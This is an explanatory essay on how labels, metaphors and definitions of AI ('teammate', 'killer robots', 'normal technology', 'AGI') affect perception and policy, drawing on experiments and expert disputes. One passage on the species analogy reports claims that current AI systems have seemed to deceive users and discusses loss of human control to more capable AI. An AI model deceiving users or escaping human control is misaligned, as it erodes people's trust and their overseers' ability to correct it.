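Suppose someone expects a share price of $100, the system advises $120, and the person settles on $110. The weight given to the advice is (110 − 100)/(120 − 100) = 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who fully adopts it scores 1.

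People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and were more likely to follow its advice, whether the task was objective or subjective. This evidence is useful because it concerns what people did with the advice, whereas Langer and colleagues had measured only what people said about a system. It doesn't show that anyone was irrational. A "chatbot" is a program for conversation, while an "algorithm" could be a specialised forecasting tool, so someone who knows nothing else about them has some reason to prefer the algorithm for predicting share prices. By Sher and McKenzie's stricter standard, the two names are not equivalent, because they convey different information.

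Software companies now also sell AI "teammates", a label that describes a relationship more than a technology. *What's in a Name?* (2026), published in the journal *Human Factors*, reports three studies of the label's effects. The first surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at work at least weekly. Those who saw their AI as a teammate also attributed more agency (the ability to plan and pursue goals) and more conscious experience to it. The survey can't show whether the label led people to attribute a mind to the software, or whether people who already did so thought the label fit.

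The other two studies assigned the label at random. In one, 485 students imagined that a person or an AI had joined their team as a "teammate" or as "support". On a seven-point scale, the AI's average score for agency was 4.68 as a "teammate" and 4.35 as "support", a difference (about d = 0.27) that narrowly missed statistical significance. The result is inconclusive because, with roughly 120 students reading about each version of the AI, the study could reliably detect only effects above about d = 0.36. The label made no difference to the agency students saw in a human newcomer, probably because people already assume that a human colleague can plan.

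In the last study, 505 students read about either an AI "tool" or an AI "teammate", a wider contrast that produced clearer results. "Teammate" raised ratings of both agency and conscious experience. Students who saw more agency in the AI also rated it as more useful, easier to work with and more appealing to use. But among students who saw equal amounts of mind in the AI, those who had read "teammate" rated it lower on all three. These opposing effects left no significant overall difference between the labels on two of the three ratings. A company that renamed its software might see no change in a satisfaction survey and conclude that the name was harmless, when it had made some employees keener and others more resistant.

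The researchers assigned the label at random, but they could not control how much mind each student saw in the AI. Students who saw more may have already liked technology more, which would make the positive effect look larger than it is. The negative effect also has no confirmed cause. The researchers raise the possibility that a "teammate" threatens people's jobs in a way that a "tool" does not.

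In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary working paper, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of calling an AI system an "employee". They gave managers in finance and human resources the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors, and 20 minutes to review them. They told some managers that the drafts came from an AI tool, others that they came from an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex.

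Across all 813 managers, the wording had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The researchers did find effects among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. In the initial survey, 23% of managers said their companies did this. These managers' review accuracy was about 16% lower for the "AI employee" than for the "AI tool". (The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flagged items that were errors.) The share who asked for another review, when asking could cost them money, rose by 22 percentage points from 50%. Managers in this subgroup also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 more to the AI when it was called an "employee".

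If the 23% held among those who finished the experiment, only about 60 managers per version belonged to this subgroup. That is enough to reliably detect effects of about d = 0.5, but not smaller ones. Companies that put AI on their charts also tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance. The researchers checked whether company size, industry or a manager's own use of AI could explain the pattern, and none reproduced it.

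The descriptions also differed in more than the name. Managers in the "tool" group read that they had recently started using the software and had used it to draft the documents themselves. Those in the "employee" group read that ALEX-3 had joined six months earlier, reported to them, appeared on the organisational chart and had written the drafts. A manager could sensibly check a new tool more closely than a system that had already worked for the team for half a year. The human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in the subgroup did not become less accurate with his drafts, so length of service is probably not the whole explanation. Even so, the experiment tests the name and the way of organising work together.

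*AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026), published in *MIT Technology Review*, made the result sound broader than it was. It reported that people caught 18% fewer errors when they believed that an "AI employee" had done the work, but did not mention that the effect was confined to a subgroup. Readers could easily conclude that the word "employee" makes any manager careless, but the full sample does not support that conclusion. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* did mention the restriction.

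### Changing what people learn about the system

People also often confuse the effect of a name with the effect of the facts when they discuss autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban speak of "killer robots", while diplomats usually say "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The political scientist Michael Horowitz's two survey experiments, in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), did not test whether the first phrase turns more people against the weapons, because they varied the circumstances and not the name. Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups might be developing them too, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Young and Carpenter's 2018 survey experiment on "killer robots" tested whether science fiction affects opinion, which is also a separate question.

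An experiment that changed only the phrase would need about 390 people per group to detect an effect of d = 0.2, a number that an ordinary opinion survey can recruit. Horowitz's results suggest that people react strongly to the military situation, which could outweigh any effect of the phrase.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, also changed the facts, and did so deliberately. Across four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In one version Corion is autonomous. It can turn itself on, and it abandons its calculations to read about wind and heat because it has changed its mind about what to do. In another it is sentient, and a cool breeze gives it intense pleasure. Other versions give it both capacities or neither. This is an extreme form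 of emphasis framing, because the readers were in effect learning about different machines.

The descriptions greatly changed how people saw Corion. In the first experiment, people rated the version described as autonomous 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the other version 12. Describing Corion as autonomous also led people to see more mind in it (d = 1.47), as did describing it as sentient in the second experiment (d = 2.14). These effects are far larger than most that researchers have found by changing a name.

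People's fear of AI in general changed much less. In the first experiment, autonomy raised agreement with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" by d = 0.28. In the third and fourth experiments, which were larger, the effects were about 0.24 and 0.11, calculated from the published figures. Autonomy did not significantly affect support for banning advanced forms of AI in any experiment. This may be because these questions were about AI as a whole, and a reader can think Corion would be dangerous without changing their mind about other systems.

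Sentience had less consistent effects. It raised fear of harm by d = 0.32 in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third or fourth. Support for bans rose in the second experiment, fell in the third and did not change in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had appeared by the time of the third experiment, so news about it may have changed what people thought of a machine with feelings. The inconsistency may also be due to chance, since the second experiment had about 128 people per group and could reliably detect only effects of 0.35 or more, while the fourth had 1,451 people in all.

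In the fourth experiment, the researchers also removed the explicit labels for autonomy and sentience but kept the descriptions of what Corion could do. Readers still saw much more mind in the autonomous and sentient versions, and still thought that AIs deserved better treatment after reading about them. Banning a word like "autonomous" from official documents may therefore not calm the public, because readers who learn what the system does can reach the same conclusion without it.

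Some critics worry that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried people more to begin with. With samples that large, low statistical power is unlikely to explain the lack of a distraction effect. However, the experiments measured public concern, and a legislature with time for only one AI bill could still neglect present harms even if voters cared about both.

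Reading a few headlines in an online survey is also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. In *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*, Hou (2026) found only modest immediate effects from humanlike descriptions of AI, but left open the possibility that continued exposure has a larger effect over time. Testing that would be expensive because it would mean following the same people for months while they encountered different words. In ordinary life, the AI systems would also change along with the words, so it would be hard to separate their effects.

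## Metaphors and analogies for AI

Besides choosing a name for AI, people who argue about it usually compare it to something else, such as electricity, a nuclear weapon or a new species. A comparison can suggest a whole policy rather than just a quality or two, so it might influence judgments of risk more than a name does. Psychologists have tested metaphors mostly on other subjects, especially crime, and they disagree about how much metaphors influence people.

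### How a comparison carries conclusions

In 1980 the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people think in metaphors as well as speak in them. One of their examples is the metaphor that argument is war, as in "She shot down all my arguments". *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, a study of vaccine metaphors, explains the theory in terms of a *source* (war), which people already know about, and a *target* (argument), which they want to understand. People who think of an argument as a war conclude that the point is to win, and this conclusion is called an *entailment* of the metaphor. If they thought of an argument as two mechanics looking for a fault in an engine, they would expect both sides to be pleased when either one found the fault.

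According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of *structure mapping*, people draw conclusions from an analogy by matching the relations between things and ignoring most of the things' own features. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system infers that small bodies circle a large one because it attracts them, not that the nucleus is hot and yellow. People also prefer relations that explain one another to separate resemblances. This suggests checking an analogy by finding the relations that support its conclusion in the source and seeing whether they also hold in the target.

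Take the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons.

| Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|
| States own them and decide whether to use them. | Armies use AI, but private companies build most of the leading systems and sell access to them. |
| An accident or false alarm could kill huge numbers of people. | A serious accident is possible, and it could begin with something the system did that nobody ordered. A warhead cannot launch itself. |
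| The more countries have them, the more chances there are for someone to use them. | This holds for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. |
| Each new bomb needs more scarce material. | Training a leading system takes a great many advanced chips, but copying a finished one takes only a file transfer. |
| They have almost no civilian use. | One system can write a school newsletter and look for weaknesses in a bank's software. |

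The analogy with nuclear weapons is a much stronger argument for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that inspects data centres than for one that keeps count of finished systems. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They can do this because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large facilities can make, and inspectors can visit those facilities and measure the material. Advanced chips could play a similar role to uranium during training, because training a leading system takes a large data centre. Once training is over, however, anyone with the file can copy the system and run it on far fewer chips.

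*AI is Like…* argues that an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable for a comparison as a whole, but a conclusion drawn from it can still be false. For example, comparing AI to nuclear weapons could lead someone to expect, wrongly, that inspectors can count copies of an AI system as they count warheads.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) is the best-known test of whether metaphors change the policies people want. The two psychologists gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, but both versions gave the same crime figures. When the researchers asked what the city should do, 74% of the students who read about a beast proposed enforcement,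 such as more police or new jails, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed reforms such as better schools.

In the second experiment in *Metaphors We Think With*, the two versions of the report differed only in one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was almost as large (71% for "beast" against 54% for "virus"). In the third, people gave a synonym for one of the two words before reading a report that contained neither. The two groups' answers were then almost the same (64% against 65%), so thinking of a beast beforehand was not enough to produce the gap. In the last two experiments, people chose one issue to investigate further. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40% of the "beast" readers chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the "virus" readers. When it was in the last sentence, it had no significant effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred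 that readers use an early metaphor to interpret whatever follows. Few readers noticed the metaphor's influence. Only 3% of the students in the first experiment named it as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics.

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) raised three objections to the earlier research on beast and virus metaphors for crime. No participants had read a neutral version, so it was unclear whether the beast, the virus or both had influenced them. They also hadn't stated a preference before reading. Finally, the report contained other metaphors that could suit either a beast or a virus, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that called crime a "problem", wrote plainer versions of the text, and in two of their four experiments asked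 people to rank five policies before and after reading.

They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. The first three, with about 250 people each, had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026 people. It scored people from 0, if their top two policies were both reforms, to 2, if both were enforcement. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* reports average scores of 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments where people also ranked policies beforehand, people moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whichever word they had read. They may have been answering two different questions, since the first ranking concerned a country's top ten cities and the second a single city where crime had soared.

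Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement. In 2011, people placed these programmes at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but by 2014 a new group placed them at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified the policy as reform and pooled data from Steen's fourth experiment with a new one of their own, for 876 people in all. In the pooled data, 34.0% of "beast" readers put an enforcement policy first, compared with 29.6% of "virus" readers.

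This is weak support for the original claim. If the metaphor had no effect, a gap of at least 4.4 points would still occur about one time in six, and the gap was statistically significant only in a model that controlled for factors such as party and sex. Under the old classification, the same data seemed to show that the virus metaphor made people *more* inclined towards enforcement. The pooled data contain better evidence, which doesn't depend on any classification. The metaphor significantly changed which of the five policies people chose, mainly because 32% of "virus" readers picked neighbourhood watch, compared with 20% of "beast" readers.

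The most convincing part of the reply is a new experiment in which 521 people chose between just two policies, more street patrols or better education. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of those who read the "beast" metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the "virus" metaphor. The metaphor's effect size was just under 0.2, down from about 0.4 in the first experiment of 2011. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was almost three times as large as the gap between the metaphors, whereas Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported in 2011 that metaphors made a bigger difference than political party.

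Christmann and Göhring reproduced the main effect in German in 2016, according to FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The effect is therefore probably real, but much smaller than the first experiments suggested. Flusberg and colleagues, who include Thibodeau, report that across several versions of the experiment the effect appeared among Democrats and independents but not among Republicans, who tended to favour enforcement whatever they read.

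### What the pooled experiments show

Researchers have also pooled experiments comparing metaphors with literal language. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) found a correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change, equivalent to about d = 0.14. The correlation rose to 0.42 (about d = 0.93) when a message used a single new metaphor, early on, for a subject its audience already knew. Flusberg and colleagues cite two later analyses with similar overall results. The more recent, from 2019, covered 91 experiments on political subjects and found d = 0.11. Metaphors changed beliefs (0.29) more than attitudes (0.10) and had no significant effect on people's intentions.

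The 2019 analysis also separated metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. An experiment on words might use terms like "attack" and "battle" to describe a political debate. An experiment on concepts might use an election report about who is ahead in the polls, which treats the election as a game even if the word "game" never appears. Words had an average effect of only 0.04, compared with 0.22 for concepts. By the power formula for two groups, reliably detecting an effect of 0.04 would take nearly 10,000 people per group.

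Concepts may affect readers more through what a text emphasizes and omits than through metaphor. An election report about who is ahead, for example, is an emphasis frame because it leaves out what the candidates propose. Similarly, a single mention of an AI "race" will probably change a reader's attitudes very little, while a long article about which country is ahead may change them more, partly because of what it omits.

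Experience with the subject can matter too. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* tested warnings about loan fraud and found that calling the fraud an "enemy" or a "virus" instead of an "issue" did not change support for government action. In one of its two experiments, the war metaphor made fraud seem more severe, but only to people who had no experience of it. A strong metaphor can also backfire. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message about "a plague of immigrants" made people more favourable to immigration.

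### How analogies enter law and policy

*AI is Like…*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, sorts its 55 descriptions of AI into five groups.

| Group | What the descriptions are about | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Brain, black box, alien |
| Operation | How AI works | Evolutionary process, pattern-matcher, agent |
| Relation | How people stand towards AI | Tool, animal, slave, "mind children" |
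| Function | How people use AI | Adviser, judge, weapon, the new electricity |
| Impact | Unintended effects of AI | Pollutant, driver of catastrophic risk |

Descriptions from different groups can fit the same system. People could call the bank's loan program a pattern-matcher because of how it works, a judge because of how the bank uses it, and a source of pollution because of the electricity it consumes. Two people who call it a "judge" and a "pattern-matcher" may disagree only about which fact matters more.

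Maas describes five stages at which an analogy can affect policy. The first is invention. Some researchers argue that calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. The second is research, where an analogy affects which experts study a technology. Lawyers found it easier to study software once people compared code to legal text.

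The third stage is the political agenda. Campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines gained support by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach worked less well against "killer robots". The fourth stage is the choice of policy. If officials think of an AI system as a product, they will use product-safety law, which can miss risks that arise during development, before there is a product to sell. It can also miss harms to fundamental rights that do not fit the usual idea of consumer harm.

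The last stage is legislation and the courts, where lawyers often argue by analogy. In copyright suits against the companies behind image generators such as Midjourney, the plaintiffs called these systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of artists' work. Others replied that a generator is more like an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none. The collage analogy makes the system look like a copier, whereas training it may be lawful if the inspector analogy holds.

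The copyright example is the strongest of these because a judge who accepts an analogy can decide a case by it, even if the public never hears of it. It also shows why an analogy's influence is hard to prove. The plaintiffs' lawyers presumably chose "collage" because they wanted to win, so they may have started with the conclusion and picked an analogy to fit it. The other examples are historical, and nobody can test how the electric car would have developed without the phrase "computer on wheels".

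### What the public compares AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected Americans' own metaphors for AI. The researchers recruited 12,933 people online between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each of twelve months, and matched each month's sample to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and education. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" and then answered questions about how much they trusted AI and whether they would use it. After removing 276 answers that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, the researchers had 11,790.

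Software then grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god. They also scored how human each metaphor made AI seem. For this they used a language model, a program that estimates how likely a word is in a given place:

score = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

For "AI is a teacher", the model compares the probabilities of "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher" with that of "It is a teacher". The first two are more likely, so the score is above zero and the metaphor counts as humanlike. A similar method measured how warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem.

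Over the period, the metaphors' measured human likeness rose by 34% and their measured warmth by 41%. These features, together with the 20 common metaphor types, explained about 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

These findings do not show that metaphors cause trust. Cheng and colleagues did not assign metaphors to participants, so people's trust in AI could instead influence which metaphors they choose. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator, for example, may call AI a thief because they already distrust it. Experience could also influence both trust and metaphor. Someone who has received helpful answers from a chatbot every day for a year may trust it and compare it to a friend. In addition, the researchers'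 definition of warmth includes seeming trustworthy, so the link between warmth and trust is partly a result of that definition.

Differences between groups also make the findings harder to interpret. Women gave more humanlike metaphors than men did, yet they tend to trust AI less. Americans may have described AI as warmer in 2024 simply because the chatbots they used had become friendlier.

### An arms race

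"Race" does not appear among Maas's 55 descriptions, perhaps because it describes the countries and companies that build AI rather than AI itself. People who favour the comparison argue that governments are competing for military and economic advantage, and that a country that slowed down alone might have to live with technology and rules its rivals chose. Critics answer that there is no finishing line, that rivals can copy a leader's methods, and that each side may speed up because it hears the other talk of racing. They also worry that people who think of AI as a race will see safety tests as lost time.

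In a simple model, the two sides disagree about how much a country gains by racing while the other takes care. Suppose two countries each choose between racing and taking care. Each values the result at 3 if both take care, 1 if both race, and 0 if it takes care while the other races. If racing alone is worth 4, because the winner gains a lasting advantage, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth only 2, because a rushed system could harm the winner too, the game is a stag hunt, in which a country that expects the other to take care does better by taking care itself.

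The word "race" suggests a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt, but gives no evidence for it. The difference matters for policy. In a stag hunt, inspections that reassured each country about the other could be enough, but in a prisoner's dilemma each country would still gain by cheating, so a treaty would also need penalties. Flusberg and colleagues report that war metaphors make people feel a problem is more urgent, which is useful if a country needs speed and harmful if it needs patience. Which country is ahead also depends partly on labels because, as Maas points out, the definition of "AI" affects which measures governments use to compare countries.

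### Normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" to reject the habit of treating it like a separate species, which they find among both optimists and pessimists. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since electricity and the internet both changed the world. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it.

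Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on the difference between inventing something and getting people to use it. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the last stage, diffusion, comes when law firms adopt the tool widely. Habits, training and regulation slow diffusion. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to adapt even if the models improve very quickly.

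In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with a third researcher in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI "transformative" and expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They want serious institutional reform and a wide range of defences, of which making AI systems behave as intended is only one part. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects, and place their own position high on both axes. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, summarises their example from medicine: AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so it makes sense to ask whether trials could be redesigned.

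None of the restatement's four main theses contains the word "normal". The label was easy to misread from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor had already published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up common confusions, and the journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, told readers that the pair had never called AI boring. In ordinary speech, "normal" suggests that nobody needs to do anything special, which is nearly the opposite of what they now recommend. The chart presents their view more clearly because it separates two questions that "normal" combines.

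### A new agent or species

Others think the comparison with electricity leaves out the most important fact, that electricity does not pursue goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, considers the goals of AI systems unknowable and dangerous, according to *Prospect*. He has pointed to cases in which current systems seemed to deceive their users. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that governance and technical safety work are urgent because AI may be so unlike earlier technology, and suspects that the idea of normal technology is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, that would not be evidence that the idea is false.

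Calling an AI system a species implies more than calling it an agent. A system is an agent if it chooses its own steps towards some goal, as many AI products now do. A species also reproduces, competes for what it needs and has a long history of natural selection for survival. The comparison with a species partly holds, because people can copy AI systems, and developers keep some versions and discard others. But developers mostly select for usefulness, and the systems run on chips and electricity that people supply. The claim that AI will fight for survival as an animal does needs evidence from the behaviour of AI systems, not just the comparison.

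Defenders of the comparison can reply that it shows how a gap in capability can lead to a loss of control, which does not require AI to have animal instincts. Humans did not set out to harm gorillas, yet the gorillas' future now depends on human decisions because humans are more capable. This argument is better than a list of resemblances, but its weak point is that humans design AI systems, test them and decide when to switch them on, while gorillas had no such control over humans. The real disagreement is over whether those advantages would last as AI systems became more capable, and calling AI "normal" or a "species" does not settle it.

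The two camps also agree on a good deal. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a 2025 essay by Kapoor and others, accepts that making AI reliably do what people intend is still an unsolved problem. It recommends transparency from developers, independent audits and a ban on AI controlling critical systems by itself.

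## Disputes over "artificial general intelligence"

Companies and governments make plans around a threshold called "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, but disagree on whether anyone has crossed it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The computer scientist Toby Walsh was sceptical. He confidently predicted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

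The term "artificial general intelligence" has two origins. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a little-noticed 1997 article on military technology. A few years later, some researchers needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities. "Artificial intelligence" had come to cover chess programs and spam filters, so Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, recounts this history.

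"General" originally referred to breadth. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman or even conscious machines. But breadth is separate from skill. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

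### Rival definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. An unchanged system could therefore move closer to meeting the charter's definition because wages changed.

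Researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale that rates a system's performance and generality separately (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position: Levels of AGI*). A general system at level 1 ("emerging") does about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. Level 2 ("competent") requires it to reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, level 3 the 90th and level 4 the 99th. At level 5 it outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reaches level 5 at that one task but is not AGI, as *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence* explains. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the scale's principles, which include judging a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

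*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapts the tests psychologists use for them, and gives each ability 10 points. A system counts as AGI if it scores 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
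| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total depends heavily on how the abilities are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed earns nine points even if it can't retain anything between sessions. The total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out, so a strength in one area can make up for any weakness in another. Writing each ability as a percentage x, the score is

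(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10.

A geometric mean multiplies the ten percentages and takes the tenth root:

(x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10).

If the scores were multiplied, a single zero would make the total zero, so GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 57% on the same test results. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings could be reasonable and recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

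Legg now distinguishes two kinds of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop a new scientific theory or compose a symphony. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

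Demis Hassabis, Legg's fellow co-founder, uses "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. Hassabis has also proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915, though almost every well-educated adult would fail that test.

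Legg and Hassabis use "AGI" for different things, so their forecasts both sound like "AGI by about 2028" even though they disagree about timing. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and Legg is right about the gap between minimal and full AGI, full AGI will follow between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis expects something very similar to full AGI in 2028 or 2029.

### One system, several verdicts

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives another definition of AGI, the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize runs a series of tests meant to track progress towards AGI, and the latest puts a system in unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

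| Standard | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Can do an open-ended range of things it was not directly trained to do | Passes, as earlier language models did |
| Level 1, "emerging" AGI | Passes comfortably |
| Level 2, "competent" AGI | Unclear, because its results vary so much between kinds of task |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a human | Passes for one set of games, but this leaves most skills untested |
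| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Probably fails, since much paid work is physical |
| Has all ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Probably fails on long-term memory |
| Minimal AGI | Probably fails, since Legg said after Astra's release that it was premature to declare AGI |
| Full range of human cognitive abilities | Fails, since Hassabis expects this in two to three years |

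Some of these verdicts are uncertain. In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the verdict on memory relies partly on GPT-5's score of zero and partly on a report by 虎嗅网 that Astra invents useful notation for one task but can't carry it over to the next. Astra's results also vary by test. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can handle 12-hour tasks alone if it must succeed half the time, but only 70-minute tasks if it must succeed 80% of the time.

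The consultancy Forrester declared that AGI is here in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but its "competent" AGI only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Morris and colleagues use "competent" for a system that matches skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. A company that read both might mistakenly think that two groups of experts had endorsed the same claim.

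People can also disagree about what counts as part of the system. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's games when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning. Days after Astra's release, OpenAI raised a similar question by disclosing a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) argues that what several systems achieve together does not show what Astra can do. But *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) argues that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. On that view, the two models could be parts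 of a single AGI.

### Banning the word

The philosopher William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. This verbal dispute ends once the parties say which meaning they intend.

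In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers (2011) proposed a test called the *method of elimination*. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a claim from the original dispute that they can state without it and still disagree about. If there is no such claim, the dispute was verbal, unless the parties lack other words to state a real disagreement.

Here is how the method works on "AGI is already here".

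1. *Ban the word and its close substitutes.* The ban has to cover "general intelligence" and "human-level AI" as well, or the same argument will carry on under another name.

2. *Restate each side's claim.* Agüera y Arcas could say that language models can do an open-ended range of things that nobody directly trained them to do. Walsh could say that Astra lacks some simple abilities that children have.

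3. *Ask whether each side rejects the other's claim.* They need not, because both claims could be true. A system can write a legal brief on an unfamiliar subject and still fail at a child's puzzle. So far, the dispute is verbal.

4. *Look for a related claim that they do dispute.* One candidate is "By the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to do an accountant's job for six months with no more supervision than an accountant needs." People who say AGI is here may be more inclined to accept this than people who say it isn't.

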